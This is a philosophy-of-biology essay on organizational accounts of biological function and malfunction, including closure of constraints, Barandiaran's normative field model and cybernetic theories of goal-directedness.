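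Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme outlasts a reaction that takes a fraction of a second, but it decays over hours or days. A constraint must also affect the process it constrains. Many reactions would happen without their enzymes, but far too slowly to keep a cell alive.

Enzymes decay, so a cell has to keep making new ones. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, assemble an enzyme by following a strand of RNA. Both the ribosome and the RNA survive this process, so they are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on them. In general, one constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or maintains the first.

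A system has closure of constraints when each constraint depends in this way on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. A system with closure can still be open to its surroundings. An organism needs to take in food and get rid of heat and waste, but it makes many of the constraints that direct these flows. The water cycle doesn't, since water moving from sea to cloud to river and back does not produce the sun that warms the sea.

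The 2009 paper also uses "closure" for flames, because the flame and the burning that produces it sustain each other. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reserve the word for systems with several mutually dependent constraints. This usage is clearer, and it explains why they think a flame has no functional parts.

### A cell that makes its own membrane

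A hypothetical cell with only a membrane, DNA, enzymes, and other proteins is enough to show how closure works.

| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the substances inside at the right concentrations | Enzymes that make its molecules |
| Enzymes and other proteins | Make membrane molecules, build new proteins, and copy and repair DNA | DNA as a template, and the concentrations that the membrane maintains |
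| DNA | Acts as a template for new proteins | Proteins that copy and repair it |

If the membrane tears badly, the substances inside leak out and the reactions slow down. The cell then makes fewer new membrane molecules, so it can't mend the tear, and more leaks out. Its proteins go on decaying and it can no longer replace them, so the cell soon ceases to exist. Damage to the DNA would also destroy the cell, but more slowly, because the cell would first run out of working enzymes and then of membrane.

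A flame, like a cell, contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to one structure, the flame itself. That structure melts wax and draws in air, among other things, without building a separate part for each job. A cell does build separate parts for separate jobs, which Mossio and colleagues call organizational differentiation. This gives them a reason to distinguish the function of the membrane from that of the DNA.

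### The definition applied to the heart

Their definition has three conditions. A trait has a function if and only if:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is organizationally differentiated.

A heart meets all three conditions. By pumping blood, it supplies the body's cells with nutrients, removes their waste, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body built the heart and keeps it in repair. The body also has many other organs that help maintain it in other ways. In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez make the minor objection that these conditions establish only that the heart has a function, not which function it has. They think this would be easy to fix, presumably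 by saying that the function is whatever effect satisfies the first condition.

Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, since an animal doesn't produce the oxygen it breathes. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful to the animal but not functional. We can say what oxygen is for, but its usefulness to the animal doesn't explain why it exists.

The heart's pumping helps to explain why the heart is there. The woman with the weak heart is alive today because her heart pumped last year, and because she stayed alive, her body could go on maintaining the heart. This is much the kind of explanation Wright's formula requires, and it doesn't need to mention her ancestors. On this account, the mutant bacterium's new enzyme has a function as soon as it helps to maintain the bacterium that makes it. The accidental double's heart presumably gets its function a little after the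 double appears, once its pumping has kept the body going and the body has begun to maintain it. A part that no longer does what selection favoured it for has lost its function.

The first condition needs refining to account for eyes, because blind people survive. But a woman who loses her sight has to find new ways of getting food and moving around. Mossio and colleagues call each possible way of staying alive a regime of self-maintenance. Eyes are indispensable to a sighted person's regime, though not to human life. The first condition therefore concerns the organization the system has now, and losing a functional part may change that organization without killing the organism.

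### From "it would perish" to "it ought to"

Mossio and colleagues think that this description of how organisms keep going also supplies a standard of evaluation. They argue that a self-maintaining system's activity is relevant to the system itself because its existence depends on that activity. The system and its parts must behave in certain ways, "otherwise it would cease to exist", and these conditions of existence are the norms of its activity. Saborido and colleagues call such norms intrinsic because no outside observer imposes them, and naturalized because they rest on a fact about the system and not on a moral or metaphysical principle.

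The first half of the argument doesn't depend on an observer. If the membrane of a bacterium on the sea floor tears, the bacterium will die even if nobody knows or cares. But it is much less clear how we get from what would happen to what ought to happen.

Compare the cell with rain. There would be no rain if the sun didn't warm the sea, and this too is true whatever anyone thinks. Yet it doesn't follow that the sun ought to warm the sea, or that a dimmer sun would be failing at its job. A defender of the organizational account will reply that rain does nothing to maintain the sun, so there is no closure. We can add closure and see whether it helps:

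1. The enzymes will continue to exist only if the membrane holds the cell together.
2. The membrane will continue to exist only if the enzymes make new molecules for it.
3. So if either stops working, both will disappear.
4. So each ought to go on working.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. The rain example involved one causal fact, and this case involves two that form a loop. This difference matters for explaining how the system works. But the second causal fact is no more a norm than the first, and the cause's location inside the system doesn't make it one.

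The same gap remains if "existence" means something more specific, such as being produced or being maintained once produced. For example, "the enzymes ought to work, otherwise the cell would not produce a membrane" still has it. Talking about the whole organism instead of its parts does not help either, because what would bring the organism to an end is still a causal fact.

On a more abstract reading, closure is a pattern of relations rather than a sequence of events, and nothing outside a closed system could count as a constraint of the relevant kind, just as nobody can be a tenant without a landlord. That may be true, but if so, it is true by definition. It doesn't follow that the enzyme ought to work, any more than it follows from the definition of "tenant" that a tenant ought to pay the rent.

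A defender might argue instead that the conditions of a part's existence set the standard because they explain why the part is there. But this explanation is causal, and explaining why something exists doesn't imply that it ought to do anything. The selected-effects account faces the same question of whether past selection sets a standard for a part or only explains why it exists.

The argument seems convincing partly because "must" is ambiguous. A traveller who wants to be in London by noon must catch the nine o'clock train, but this doesn't settle whether she ought to go to London. "The membrane must hold, otherwise the cell would die" is the same kind of claim. This is easy to miss when we describe a cell as doing things in order to survive, which makes it sound like a traveller with a destination. Organizational theorists explain such descriptions in causal terms, so they can't rely on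 the suggestion that the cell has a goal.

Another reason is that most of us think it is good for living things to go on living, and adding this as a premise makes the conclusion much easier to reach. Holt thinks the organizational account already contains this premise, because it claims that existence has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system, which she reads as placing a value on existence. If she is right, the account relies on a value judgement that still needs a defence, as McLaughlin's did. Its defenders could adopt the value judgement openly, but this would weaken their claim to have found norms in facts about how organisms work.

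They could also give up the inference and stipulate that a part of a closed system is "supposed" to do whatever helps maintain that system. They would then argue that this definition is useful in explaining organisms, much as Millikan defends her own theoretical definition. Whether a particular membrane met the standard would still not depend on an observer. But biologists would have chosen the standard because it helps them explain things, and it is an open question how objective that makes it.

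I think this is the most promising option for the organizational account, if "supposed to" need not mean more than this.

It would also give a reason to prefer one goal state to others, which Weber's formula doesn't. The heart is still there because the body has persisted, and hardly at all because its beat is audible. But the definition doesn't explain why a dying cell has gone *wrong* and not merely stopped.

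### Panic attacks, heart sounds and headaches

Garson objects that the organizational account gives functions to too many things. One of his examples is panic disorder. Suppose a man notices his heart racing and takes it as a sign of danger. His fear makes his heart race faster, which frightens him more. The fear and the racing heart are distinct and sustain each other, so the attack looks like a small self-maintaining system. Yet nobody thinks his heart is supposed to race in order to keep him frightened.

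The natural reply is that the relevant system is the man, and the attack does nothing to maintain him. Saborido and colleagues make a similar point about cancer. They concede that if we define functions by how a trait reproduces itself, we may have to say that a cancerous growth has a function, so they ask instead whether the trait maintains the whole organization.

This works only if we know which whole to consider. According to Holt, organizational theorists hold that an animal has closure and that a single cell inside it can too. A cancer cell maintains itself in much the same way as any other cell, so its membrane has a function relative to the cell, even though the patient would be better off if the cell burst. We say much the same about parasites, so this isn't absurd. But the definition gives us a standard only after we have picked a system, and the patient and the cancer cell both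 qualify.

The sound of the heart also poses a problem for the account. When a doctor hears a murmur and treats the patient, the sound has helped to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Mossio and colleagues accept that making a sound might then be a function of the heart, and that noses might have the function of supporting glasses. They call these secondary functions. A trait's primary function is its contribution to the most basic regime of self-maintenance that can produce and maintain the trait. People needed their hearts to pump long before there were doctors to listen for murmurs, so pumping is the heart's primary function and making a sound is at most a secondary one.

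This ranks the heart's pumping above its thumping without appealing to what anyone values, and does so more convincingly than Cummins's remarks about complexity. But Mossio and colleagues say that what counts as the most basic regime depends on the context in which we define the class of systems, so the ranking is not completely fixed.

They also say that how often a contribution occurs doesn't affect whether it is a function, which makes lucky accidents a problem. The headache that saved a man from a bomb helped to maintain the body that produced it, and it seems to meet all three conditions. They could reply that one lucky escape isn't a regime of self-maintenance. That sounds right, but the obvious reason is that the escape happened only once, and then frequency would matter.

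### Traits that serve others

Some traits do little or nothing for the organism that has them. A honeybee's sting helps to protect her colony, but she usually dies after stinging a mammal because the barbed sting stays in its skin. Greylag geese have calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early. Sperm are the clearest case. A father's body makes them, but they help to bring about his child rather than maintain him, and the child's body didn't make them. So neither father nor child meets both of the first two conditions.

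Craig Delancey, a philosopher sympathetic to the general approach, responded with two definitions of function, one for traits that help sustain themselves within one organism and another for traits that help produce new traits of the same type in another organism. Saborido and colleagues want a single definition. They consider treating a species as a self-maintaining system, but they take seriously Delancey's complaint that species have no clear boundaries or stable form. They find ecosystems more promising, though they don't think they need ecosystems to explain the function of sperm.

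Their solution begins with an ordinary body, which constantly replaces its material and changes greatly as it grows. We still treat the child and the adult as one self-maintaining organization, because each stage passes its organization to the next through a material connection. Reproduction also involves a material connection, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring. They conclude that parent and offspring are stages of one longer organization, which produces sperm and which sperm help to maintain. Whether we consider the individual or the longer system is only a question of "zooming" and depends on what we want to explain.

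They support this with an example from chemistry. Suppose a simple self-producing system makes new components at a rate of 5 per cent an hour and loses 3 per cent. It will grow and eventually divide. If the rates are reversed, it will shrink and disappear. It will stay the same size only if the two rates match exactly, which is very unlikely. Among such systems, then, reproduction is the usual way of lasting rather than an extra activity added to self-maintenance.

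To account for the bee's sting, the system must include more than a parent and its offspring, because worker bees rarely have offspring. We could include the queen, since both the worker and the young queens the worker defends came from the queen's body. The sting would then help to maintain a different branch of the family from the worker's own. This extension seems reasonable, but it makes the system look more like a lineage.

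### Has the account become historical?

Artiga and Martínez argue that once the system includes several generations, the organizational account is a historical one. They ask what gives a particular donkey's semen a function. That semen may never fertilise anything, and even if it does, this won't explain why the donkey produced it. The donkey exists, and so produces semen, because earlier semen helped its ancestors to reproduce. Historical accounts use this same sort of fact to assign functions.

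The only way to avoid this, they argue, is to treat all the semen in the lineage as one scattered object, which exists partly because of what it did earlier. They find this outlandish because it would mean that a man has the same sperm as his father but a different heart. Saborido and colleagues had accepted something close to it when they said that reproductive traits in parent and offspring can count as the same item if self-maintenance is the criterion.

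Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have helped maintain the donkey lineage, and the lineage has kept producing hearts. They ask why, if the lineage determines the function of semen, it doesn't also determine the function of hearts. If it did, the organizational account would lose its main advantage, which was to connect a part's function with what the part does now.

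The argument about semen is less convincing when extended to hearts. A heart's past pumping helps explain why that heart still exists, so it can meet both conditions within one lifetime. The fact that semen can't is a reason to treat the two differently, though it also suggests that Delancey was right to want two definitions.

In *Functions, Organization and Etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) reply that their critics have misunderstood closure. They say the relevant system is not the lineage. Closure describes a network of mutual dependences without reference to time, so the order in which things produced one another doesn't matter.

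If so, the past no longer determines the function of semen. But the original account explained the heart's presence by its effects, and that explanation depends on events in time, since earlier pumping leads to the heart's later survival. Holt notes that the circle exists only in the abstract description. In time there is just a chain of causes, and she says organizational theorists refer to this chain whenever they explain how organization gives rise to purposes. They still have to show how a pattern with no order in time can explain why a part is there.

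### Cells that destroy themselves

Holt discusses caspase-3, an enzyme that helps dismantle the cell containing it during programmed cell death, or apoptosis. This differs from the bee's sting and the donkey's semen, which leave some larger system intact and don't have to destroy the system that made them. Healthy cells contain another enzyme, CAD, that can cut up DNA, along with an inhibitor that keeps it inactive. When a cell receives a signal to die, caspase-3 cuts the inhibitor, releasing CAD to break up the cell's DNA. Caspase-3 also helps break the cell into fragments, which other cells then engulf.

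Biologists have no doubt that programmed cell death is useful. It removes the tissue between the fingers of an embryo and gets rid of cells with damaged DNA or viral infections. Holt cites an estimate that about 10 billion cells die this way every day in an adult human, which balances the production of new ones. But caspase-3 doesn't help maintain the cell that makes it, so it fails the first condition if we treat the cell as the system.

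The obvious answer is that caspase-3 helps to maintain the body. Holt sees three problems with this:

- A single enzyme molecule has too little influence to be a constraint on the whole body. Montévil and Mossio themselves say that it takes whole populations of cells to constrain anything at that level.
- Caspase-3 contributes to the body by destroying itself along with its cell, so its contribution doesn't help to maintain it.
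- If the function of caspase-3 comes from the body, it is hard to see why the functions of the cell's other parts don't come from the body too. There would then be no need to treat the cell as a closed system of its own.

An organizational theorist might answer the first two by talking about caspase-3 in general rather than single molecules. Caspase-3 in damaged cells has helped keep the body alive, and the living body goes on making caspase-3 in other cells. This forms a loop without appealing to ancestors. But the molecules that helped keep the body alive are not the ones it now maintains, so the problem of the donkey's semen recurs within a single lifetime.

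Holt proposes to follow Delancey and accept more than one way of having a function. A part can have a function by helping to maintain the system it belongs to, or by benefiting other systems of the same type. The second way also covers some single-celled algae, which have no larger body to save. When one of these cells destroys itself, it can help neighbouring cells of its own kind to reproduce while harming neighbours of a different strain.

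This fits what biologists say about cell death, but it is a problem for the argument about norms. When caspase-3 works properly, the cell dies, and when it fails, the cell may survive. So the cell's own survival can't explain why caspase-3 should dismantle it. In an animal, we can appeal to the survival of the body instead. In the algae, we have to appeal to the success of relatives, so the standard no longer comes from the organism whose part we are evaluating.

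## Malfunction as the test of a standard

If a damaged cell survives because its caspase-3 didn't work, a biologist will say that the enzyme failed. Nobody would say this of a planet whose orbit becomes unstable. The planet drifts off course, but it was never supposed to stay on course, so nothing has gone wrong with it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, argues from this contrast that without the possibility of failure, "function" would add nothing to a description of what a part does. (A space agency might use the planet's orbit to steer a probe towards a comet, and the orbit could then be better or worse for the job. But that standard comes from the agency's project, not from the planet.)

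He adds that a part can do its job better or worse, as well as succeed or fail. Two accounts may therefore agree that hearts are for pumping but disagree about which hearts have failed, and how badly.

### A heart with a hole in its septum

Suppose a girl is born with a hole in her septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart. At each beat, some of the blood that has just returned from her lungs leaks through the hole and goes back to them. Her heart therefore sends only 3 litres of blood a minute to the rest of her body, compared with an average of 4 for girls her age, and she tires easily.

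Cummins, as before, would say only that her heart lacks the function of supplying 4 litres a minute, so it hasn't failed at anything.

Boorse compares her heart with those of other girls her age. It supplies 75 per cent of the average, so it is abnormal if the threshold is 80 per cent and normal if it is 70, and he leaves the choice of threshold to convention. In *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, Saborido and Moreno (2015) take up Peter Schwartz's objection to this, which he calls the "line-drawing problem". Vagueness alone is a weak objection, since some people are tall even though no exact height makes a person tall. Saborido and Moreno's stronger complaint is that comparing this girl with other people leaves out what the condition does to her. She would tire just as easily if every girl had a hole in her heart and 3 litres were the average.

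Neander compares the girl's heart with those of her ancestors. In a 1995 paper that Barandiaran quotes, she wrote that a part functions properly when it can do what selection favoured it for and "malfunctions when it cannot". The girl's heart pumps, so the result depends on how one describes what selection favoured, as it did with the frog's snap. If selection favoured hearts simply for pumping, hers is working. More plausibly, selection favoured hearts for supplying enough blood for an active life, which hers can't do. But Neander's criterion only separates parts that can do their job from those that can't. To say how bad the girl's heart is, a selected-effects theorist needs a further measure, such as how much blood ancestral hearts had to supply.

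A hole between the heart's upper chambers is not a defect before birth, when everyone has one and it lets blood bypass lungs that are not yet breathing air. Boorse can allow for this by comparing hearts within one age group. Neander can say that selection favoured hearts that have the hole before birth and close it afterwards.

### Whether a defective heart is still a heart

Paul Davies argues that selected-effects theorists can't say that the girl's heart has malfunctioned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his objection, these theorists classify parts by function, so a part that can't perform the function doesn't belong to the class. Selection favoured hearts that could supply enough blood over hearts that couldn't. If only hearts with that ability have the function, the girl's heart never had that function, and the standard for such hearts doesn't apply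 to hers.

The theorist might widen the class to include every variant, good or bad. Davies thinks this gives functions to the wrong traits. In woods blackened by soot, for example, birds ate fewer dark peppered moths than pale ones because the dark ones were harder to see. Selection favoured dark wings because they hid the moths, and it would be odd to give pale wings the same function just because they are also a variant of wing colour.

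Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the objection applies at most to defects present from birth. Suppose a man's septum tears after a heart attack. His heart could pump well before the attack, so it belonged to the class, and Davies gives no reason why it should drop out when it loses this ability. The girl's heart never had the ability, so Sullivan-Bissett adds a condition about structure. Roughly, on her version of the account, a part has the function of pumping blood if it meets two conditions:

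1. It has one of the range of structures that hearts can have, including defective ones.
2. It descends from parts with such structures that pumped blood and that selection favoured for doing so.

One of her examples is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which a mutation in a single gene, TBX5, causes defects of the arms and heart, often including a hole in the septum. The rest of the heart develops much as usual and still pumps, though less effectively. Such a heart meets both conditions, so it has the function of pumping even though it pumps badly. If development had produced only a shapeless lump of tissue, there would be no heart to malfunction.

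Sullivan-Bissett describes the acceptable range as what development might produce in a "reasonable attempt" at making a heart. This would be circular if deciding what was reasonable required knowing how a heart ought to work. But an embryologist can compare which genes were active and which tissues formed without knowing that. Some cases will be borderline, but a heart with four chambers and a hole is not. Sullivan-Bissett therefore has a good answer to the objection about classification. Davies also questions why descent from successful hearts should set any standard for one with a hole, and a better way of classifying hearts doesn't answer that.

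### Failing to meet a new demand

Organizational theorists have a different problem with the girl's heart. It helps to maintain the body that maintains it, so it seems to be performing its function, and it would stop doing so if she died. These theorists therefore have no way to classify a living person's heart as working badly.

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio responded with what Barandiaran calls the dual-order theory. It distinguishes the processes that keep an organism going, such as circulation and digestion, from the mechanisms that regulate those processes. Each kind of process has its own norms, and a part malfunctions when it meets the first kind of norm but not the second. Moreno and Mossio illustrate this in a 2015 book with a coronary artery, which carries blood to the heart muscle:

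1. While the person is resting, the artery carries enough blood.
2. Danger appears, and the nervous system shifts the body into a state of stress.
3. The heart pumps faster, so the artery needs to widen.
4. The artery is too stiff to widen enough, so it malfunctions.

Similarly, 3 litres a minute may be enough for the girl while she is sitting down. When she runs upstairs, her nervous system speeds up her heart, but much of the extra blood leaks through the hole and her muscles don't get what they need. Her heart has therefore malfunctioned by the standard of what her own body requires, and we can tell this without measuring another girl's heart.

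Barandiaran gives two counterexamples. In the first, a coronary artery stiffens and narrows while the person is at rest. It already carries too little blood and will cause harm in time, but there has been no shift to a state of stress, so the definition doesn't classify this as a malfunction. In the second, the girl has a larger hole and her heart can't supply enough blood even while she is sitting down. Her heart now fails the norm for resting too, so it no longer meets one norm while failing the other, and the definition classifies the milder defect as a malfunction but not this more serious one.

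In the second counterexample, the regulating mechanism fails. A person is in danger, but her nervous system doesn't trigger the stress response. This is surely a malfunction. But by the dual-order definition, the nervous system can malfunction only if some higher mechanism acts to shift it and it doesn't respond. There may be no higher mechanism, and if there is one, the same question arises about that mechanism.

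Saborido and Moreno's own paper gives a looser definition, which seems to avoid the first counterexample. They say that a part malfunctions if:

1. The organism depends on the part's performing its function within a certain range.
2. The part can't perform it within that range.
3. The organism's regulatory system reacts to the failure.
4. The reaction doesn't fully make up for it.

They apply this to heart failure. The heart can't supply blood at the rate the body needs, and the body reacts by limiting movement, among other things. The patient survives but can no longer run or hunt. The conditions don't require a shift from rest to stress, so an artery that narrows at rest can qualify. The second counterexample remains, because a body whose regulatory system has failed may not react at all and so may not meet the third condition.

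The fourth condition also has a surprising consequence. Saborido and Moreno discuss aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and on their view the valve isn't malfunctioning as long as the heart fully compensates. A normal valve has an opening of 3 to 4 square centimetres, and blood flow is hardly disturbed until the opening shrinks to less than a third of its normal size. After that, the heart has to push harder. The difference in pressure across the valve is about 10 to 15 millimetres of mercury when the opening is between 1.3 and 1.5 square centimetres, and can reach 70 when it is 0.6. The heart's muscle wall thickens in response and may keep up the flow for years. A cardiologist who saw a scan during that time would probably say that something was wrong with the valve and that the thicker muscle was compensating for it.

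Barandiaran traces the trouble to two assumptions in Moreno and Mossio's account: that a part either has a function or doesn't, and that regulation is a switch from one way of staying alive to another. But a heart speeds up and slows down all day without a clear switch between rest and stress. Regulation in cells is also mostly gradual, as enzymes become more or less active. Barandiaran proposes to define malfunction by how far a part falls short of what the organism needs at the time.

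### How close a cell is to collapse

His theory starts from essential variables, the quantities that have to stay within limits if an organism is to survive, such as temperature or the supply of oxygen. The range of possible values of these variables and of the conditions that affect them contains three regions:

- In the viable region, the organism will survive indefinitely if conditions stay as they are.
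- In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive, but no possible change can save it.

Barandiaran illustrates this with an imaginary cell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

A, B and C are substances inside the cell, F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule of the membrane. One turn of the cycle uses one molecule of A and one of food, and produces two molecules of A, one of waste and one of membrane. The cell can therefore replace what it loses, as long as enough food comes in.

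To put numbers on this, he uses a simpler model from Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*. It treats all the substances that make up the cell's metabolism as one substance, A, which turns food into more of itself and also decays:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

If [A] and [F] are the concentrations of A and of food, [A] changes at the rate

d[A]/dt = (k₁/2)[F][A]² − (k₂/6)[A]³ − k₃[A]

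The first term is the production of new A from food, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.45 and k₃ = 1. Here is what the equation gives for a few starting points, if the food supply stays constant:

| Food [F] | Starting [A] | Initial rate of change | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9 | −6.98 | [A] falls to 7.57 and stays there |
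| 1.4 | 3 | +1.28 | [A] rises to 7.57 and stays there |
| 1.4 | 1 | −0.38 | [A] falls to 0 and the cell dies |
| 1.0 | 9 | −23.18 | [A] falls to 0 and the cell dies |

When [F] is 1.4, the cell is viable if [A] starts above about 1.76. Below that, A decays faster than the cell can replace it. When [F] is below about 1.1, the cell will die however much A it has, though it will take longer if it has plenty.

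More food can still save a precarious cell. With [A] at 1, the cell starts to recover if [F] rises above 2.15. Once [A] has fallen to 0.1, [F] would have to exceed 20. A real membrane limits how fast food can enter, so at some point more food can no longer save the cell, and it has entered the terminal region.

Barandiaran's standard is the smallest constant rate of change that would avert collapse. This rate depends on the cell's current state, and he calls the required rates across all states the normative field. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a slow increase in its food supply, while one close to starvation needs a fast increase. He defines the standard as a rate because a person who has missed two meals can eat gradually, as long as she starts soon enough. If the standard were only that she must not starve, nothing would count as a failure until the last moment at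 which food could save her.

Suppose a cell's food supply has to increase by at least 4 units an hour. Barandiaran would classify the part responsible for the supply according to the change it brings about:

| Change in units per hour | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | Functional | The supply increases fast enough |
| +2 | Subfunctional | The supply increases, but too slowly |
| −1 | Malfunctional | The supply decreases when it needs to increase |
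| 0 | Nonfunctional | The part does nothing when the cell needs it |

"Malfunctional" is narrower here than the ordinary word "malfunction", which would also cover a part that does its job too slowly. His definitions aren't quite consistent, because he also says a part functions properly whenever its effect correlates positively with the normative field, which makes a part that achieves +2 both properly functioning and dysfunctional. It would be clearer to say the part is working in the right direction but not fast enough.

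Barandiaran and Egbert also simulated cells that swim in search of food. A cell keeps going while food is becoming more plentiful and turns in a random direction when it isn't, but it sometimes misjudges the change. One cell went slightly the wrong way, then turned towards the food but died before it got enough. Another moved away from the food twice but survived. The model therefore allows an organism to fail and recover, which a simple contrast between living and dead does not.

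### Which part has failed

The normative field shows that the cell needs more food, but not which part is at fault. Its membrane may be letting in too little, or the cell may be swimming too slowly. Barandiaran proposes varying each part in a model, within its physical limits, to see whether this would restore the supply. If the membrane is already letting in as much as it can, the swimming may be at fault. If something is blocking the membrane's channels, an investigator can look for an earlier cause and may find that the cell lacks an enzyme to clear them.

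The girl's septum is a problem for this procedure. The fault seems to lie in the septum, because her heart muscle may already be working as hard as it can and closing the hole would restore the flow. But a septum with a large hole is also doing all that it physically can, so to find it at fault, an investigator has to ask what an intact septum would do. The obvious way to learn that is to look at other people's hearts, which is the comparison Barandiaran wanted to avoid.

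Barandiaran would probably answer that the rest of the girl's body provides the evidence. If one kidney is damaged, the other grows and filters more blood, and may do the work of both for years. He still counts the damaged kidney as dysfunctional, because the extra work gradually scars the healthy one and because the body still has the space and blood vessels for two. (Saborido and Moreno would have to say that nothing is malfunctioning as long as the healthy kidney fully makes up for the damaged one.) Similarly, the girl's lungs receive more blood than they need, which can strain them and her heart over the years. This answer works well for her and for the kidney, but it is less helpful where a body has developed with a defect from the start, adapted to it, and shows few signs of strain.

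It also raises the question of how far ahead to look. Barandiaran says that a falling food supply is not yet a dysfunction while an organism is in the viable region. If the girl's condition is stable today, her heart isn't dysfunctional over the next week but may be over the next thirty years, and over a hundred years every heart would be.

### Degrees and individuals

The accounts differ both in whether their standard comes in degrees and in where they look for it:

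| Account | The girl's heart | Does the standard come in degrees? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role (Cummins) | Lacks the function of supplying 4 litres a minute | There is nothing to fall short of | Nowhere |
| Statistical (Boorse) | Abnormal if the threshold is above 75 per cent | Yes, by distance below the average | Other girls of her age |
| Selected-effects (Neander) | Malfunctions if selection favoured supplying enough blood | Not without a further measure | Her ancestors |
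| Dual-order | Malfunctions when her body demands more than it can supply | Malfunction does, but function doesn't | Her own body |
| Normative field | Subfunctional when it increases the supply too slowly | Yes, by distance from the required change | Her own body |

An individual standard has the practical advantage that a doctor could apply it to the only known member of a species, without any averages or evolutionary history to consult. Barandiaran admits that working out the complete normative field of a real organism may be impossible because there are far too many variables. Doctors therefore still rely on averages when they treat individual patients, but on his view an average is only evidence of what a patient needs.

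Barandiaran's equations don't specify whether to measure caspase-3 by the cell or by the whole body, so someone still has to choose the system. Caspase-3 helps kill cells, so if the cell's survival is the standard, it scores worse the better it works.

Nor do they make survival the standard in the first place. A researcher who wanted to kill the cell in the model could use the same equation to work out that she had to keep [F] below about 1.1. She could then grade the cell's parts by how much they helped to starve it. Her grades would be as exact as Barandiaran's and as independent of what anyone thought of the cell, but nobody would call a low grade a malfunction. Barandiaran prefers survival because the cell wouldn't exist if its parts hadn't already met the conditions for it. Nothing similar is true of the conditions for its death, but this still doesn't show that the parts ought to do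 what keeps the cell in existence.

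## Goals of whole systems and self-evaluation

Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cells swim towards food, and an observer would say that they are trying to reach it. This ascribes a goal to the whole cell, not a function to one of its parts. If a cell really has the goal of staying alive, that might be a reason to evaluate its parts by how well they keep it alive rather than by how much they contribute to its starvation.

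### Purpose as feedback

An influential account of goals that doesn't mention minds came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a wanted one.

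Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right. It is guided by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour that reduces it.

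A thermostat is a simpler example. Suppose it switches a heater on when a room falls below 19.5 °C and off when the room rises above 20.5 °C. The heater adds 5 degrees an hour, and the room loses heat at an hourly rate of a tenth of the difference between inside and outside. When the room is at 20 °C, its temperature changes at these rates:

| Outside | Heater off (degrees an hour) | Heater on (degrees an hour) | What happens to the room |
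|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | −1 | +4 | Stays near 20 °C |
| 0 °C | −2 | +3 | Stays near 20 °C |
| −40 °C | −6 | −1 | Falls to 10 °C with the heater always on |
| 30 °C | +1 | +6 | Rises to 30 °C with the heater off |

In the first two rows, feedback keeps the room close to the set temperature. If someone wired the thermostat backwards, it would heat a warm room and leave a cold one unheated.

Feedback can also go wrong when a machine corrects itself too strongly. It overshoots, corrects again and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients whose cerebellum is diseased. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main role is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The same analysis therefore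 applies to a machine and a patient, although they are made of very different materials.

The word "interpret" in their definition seems to leave the goal to the observer. They admit that the definition is vague but insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". For a thermostat, an experiment can settle at least part of the question. If someone puts a candle under it, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. Whatever its owner wants, the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own metal strip, which normally matches the room's.

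### The same outcome from different starting points

The philosopher Ernest Nagel focused more on the pattern of behaviour than on signals from a goal. Babcock and McShea's *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) credits him and Gerd Sommerhoff with identifying two hallmarks of goal-directed systems. Persistence is returning to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding such a course from various starting points. The thermostat's room has both. When it is 0 °C outside, the room warms by 3.3 degrees an hour if it starts at 17 °C and cools by 2.3 degrees an hour if it starts at 23 °C.

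But a room whose heater is stuck on also ends up at the same temperature from any starting point, which is 50 °C if it is 0 °C outside. Nagel excluded cases like this by requiring that the factors which compensate for each other be independent. In the room with the stuck heater, heat loss increases with temperature until it matches the heater's output. In a room with a thermostat, the heater could be on or off at any temperature if nothing connected it to the temperature. If it warms up outside from 0 to 10 °C, the room with the stuck heater goes from 50 to 60 °C, while the room with the thermostat stays near 20 °C. Independence may still not be enough for a system to have a goal, since Bedau's elaborate pendulum didn't have one.

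Goals that don't exist are a problem for the feedback account. A dog may dig for a bone that someone has taken away, and an alchemist may spend his life looking for the philosopher's stone, but neither can receive signals from the object of the search or end up in a definite relation to it.

Nagel's criterion works for the dog, which would have reached the bone from many starting points if the bone had still been there. It can also identify a goal that a system never reaches. When it is −40 °C outside, the thermostat keeps the heater on all day, just as if the heater were stuck, but if the weather warmed enough, it would switch the heater off when the room got close to 20 °C. The criterion doesn't work for the alchemist, because no change in his circumstances would lead him to the philosopher's stone. To say what he is looking for, we have to mention how he thinks of it.

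A thermostat has no thoughts, but it can be set to 20 degrees even if the room has never been that warm. Near the end of their paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the error as the difference between the present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This description no longer requires the goal to exist, but something has to determine the final state.

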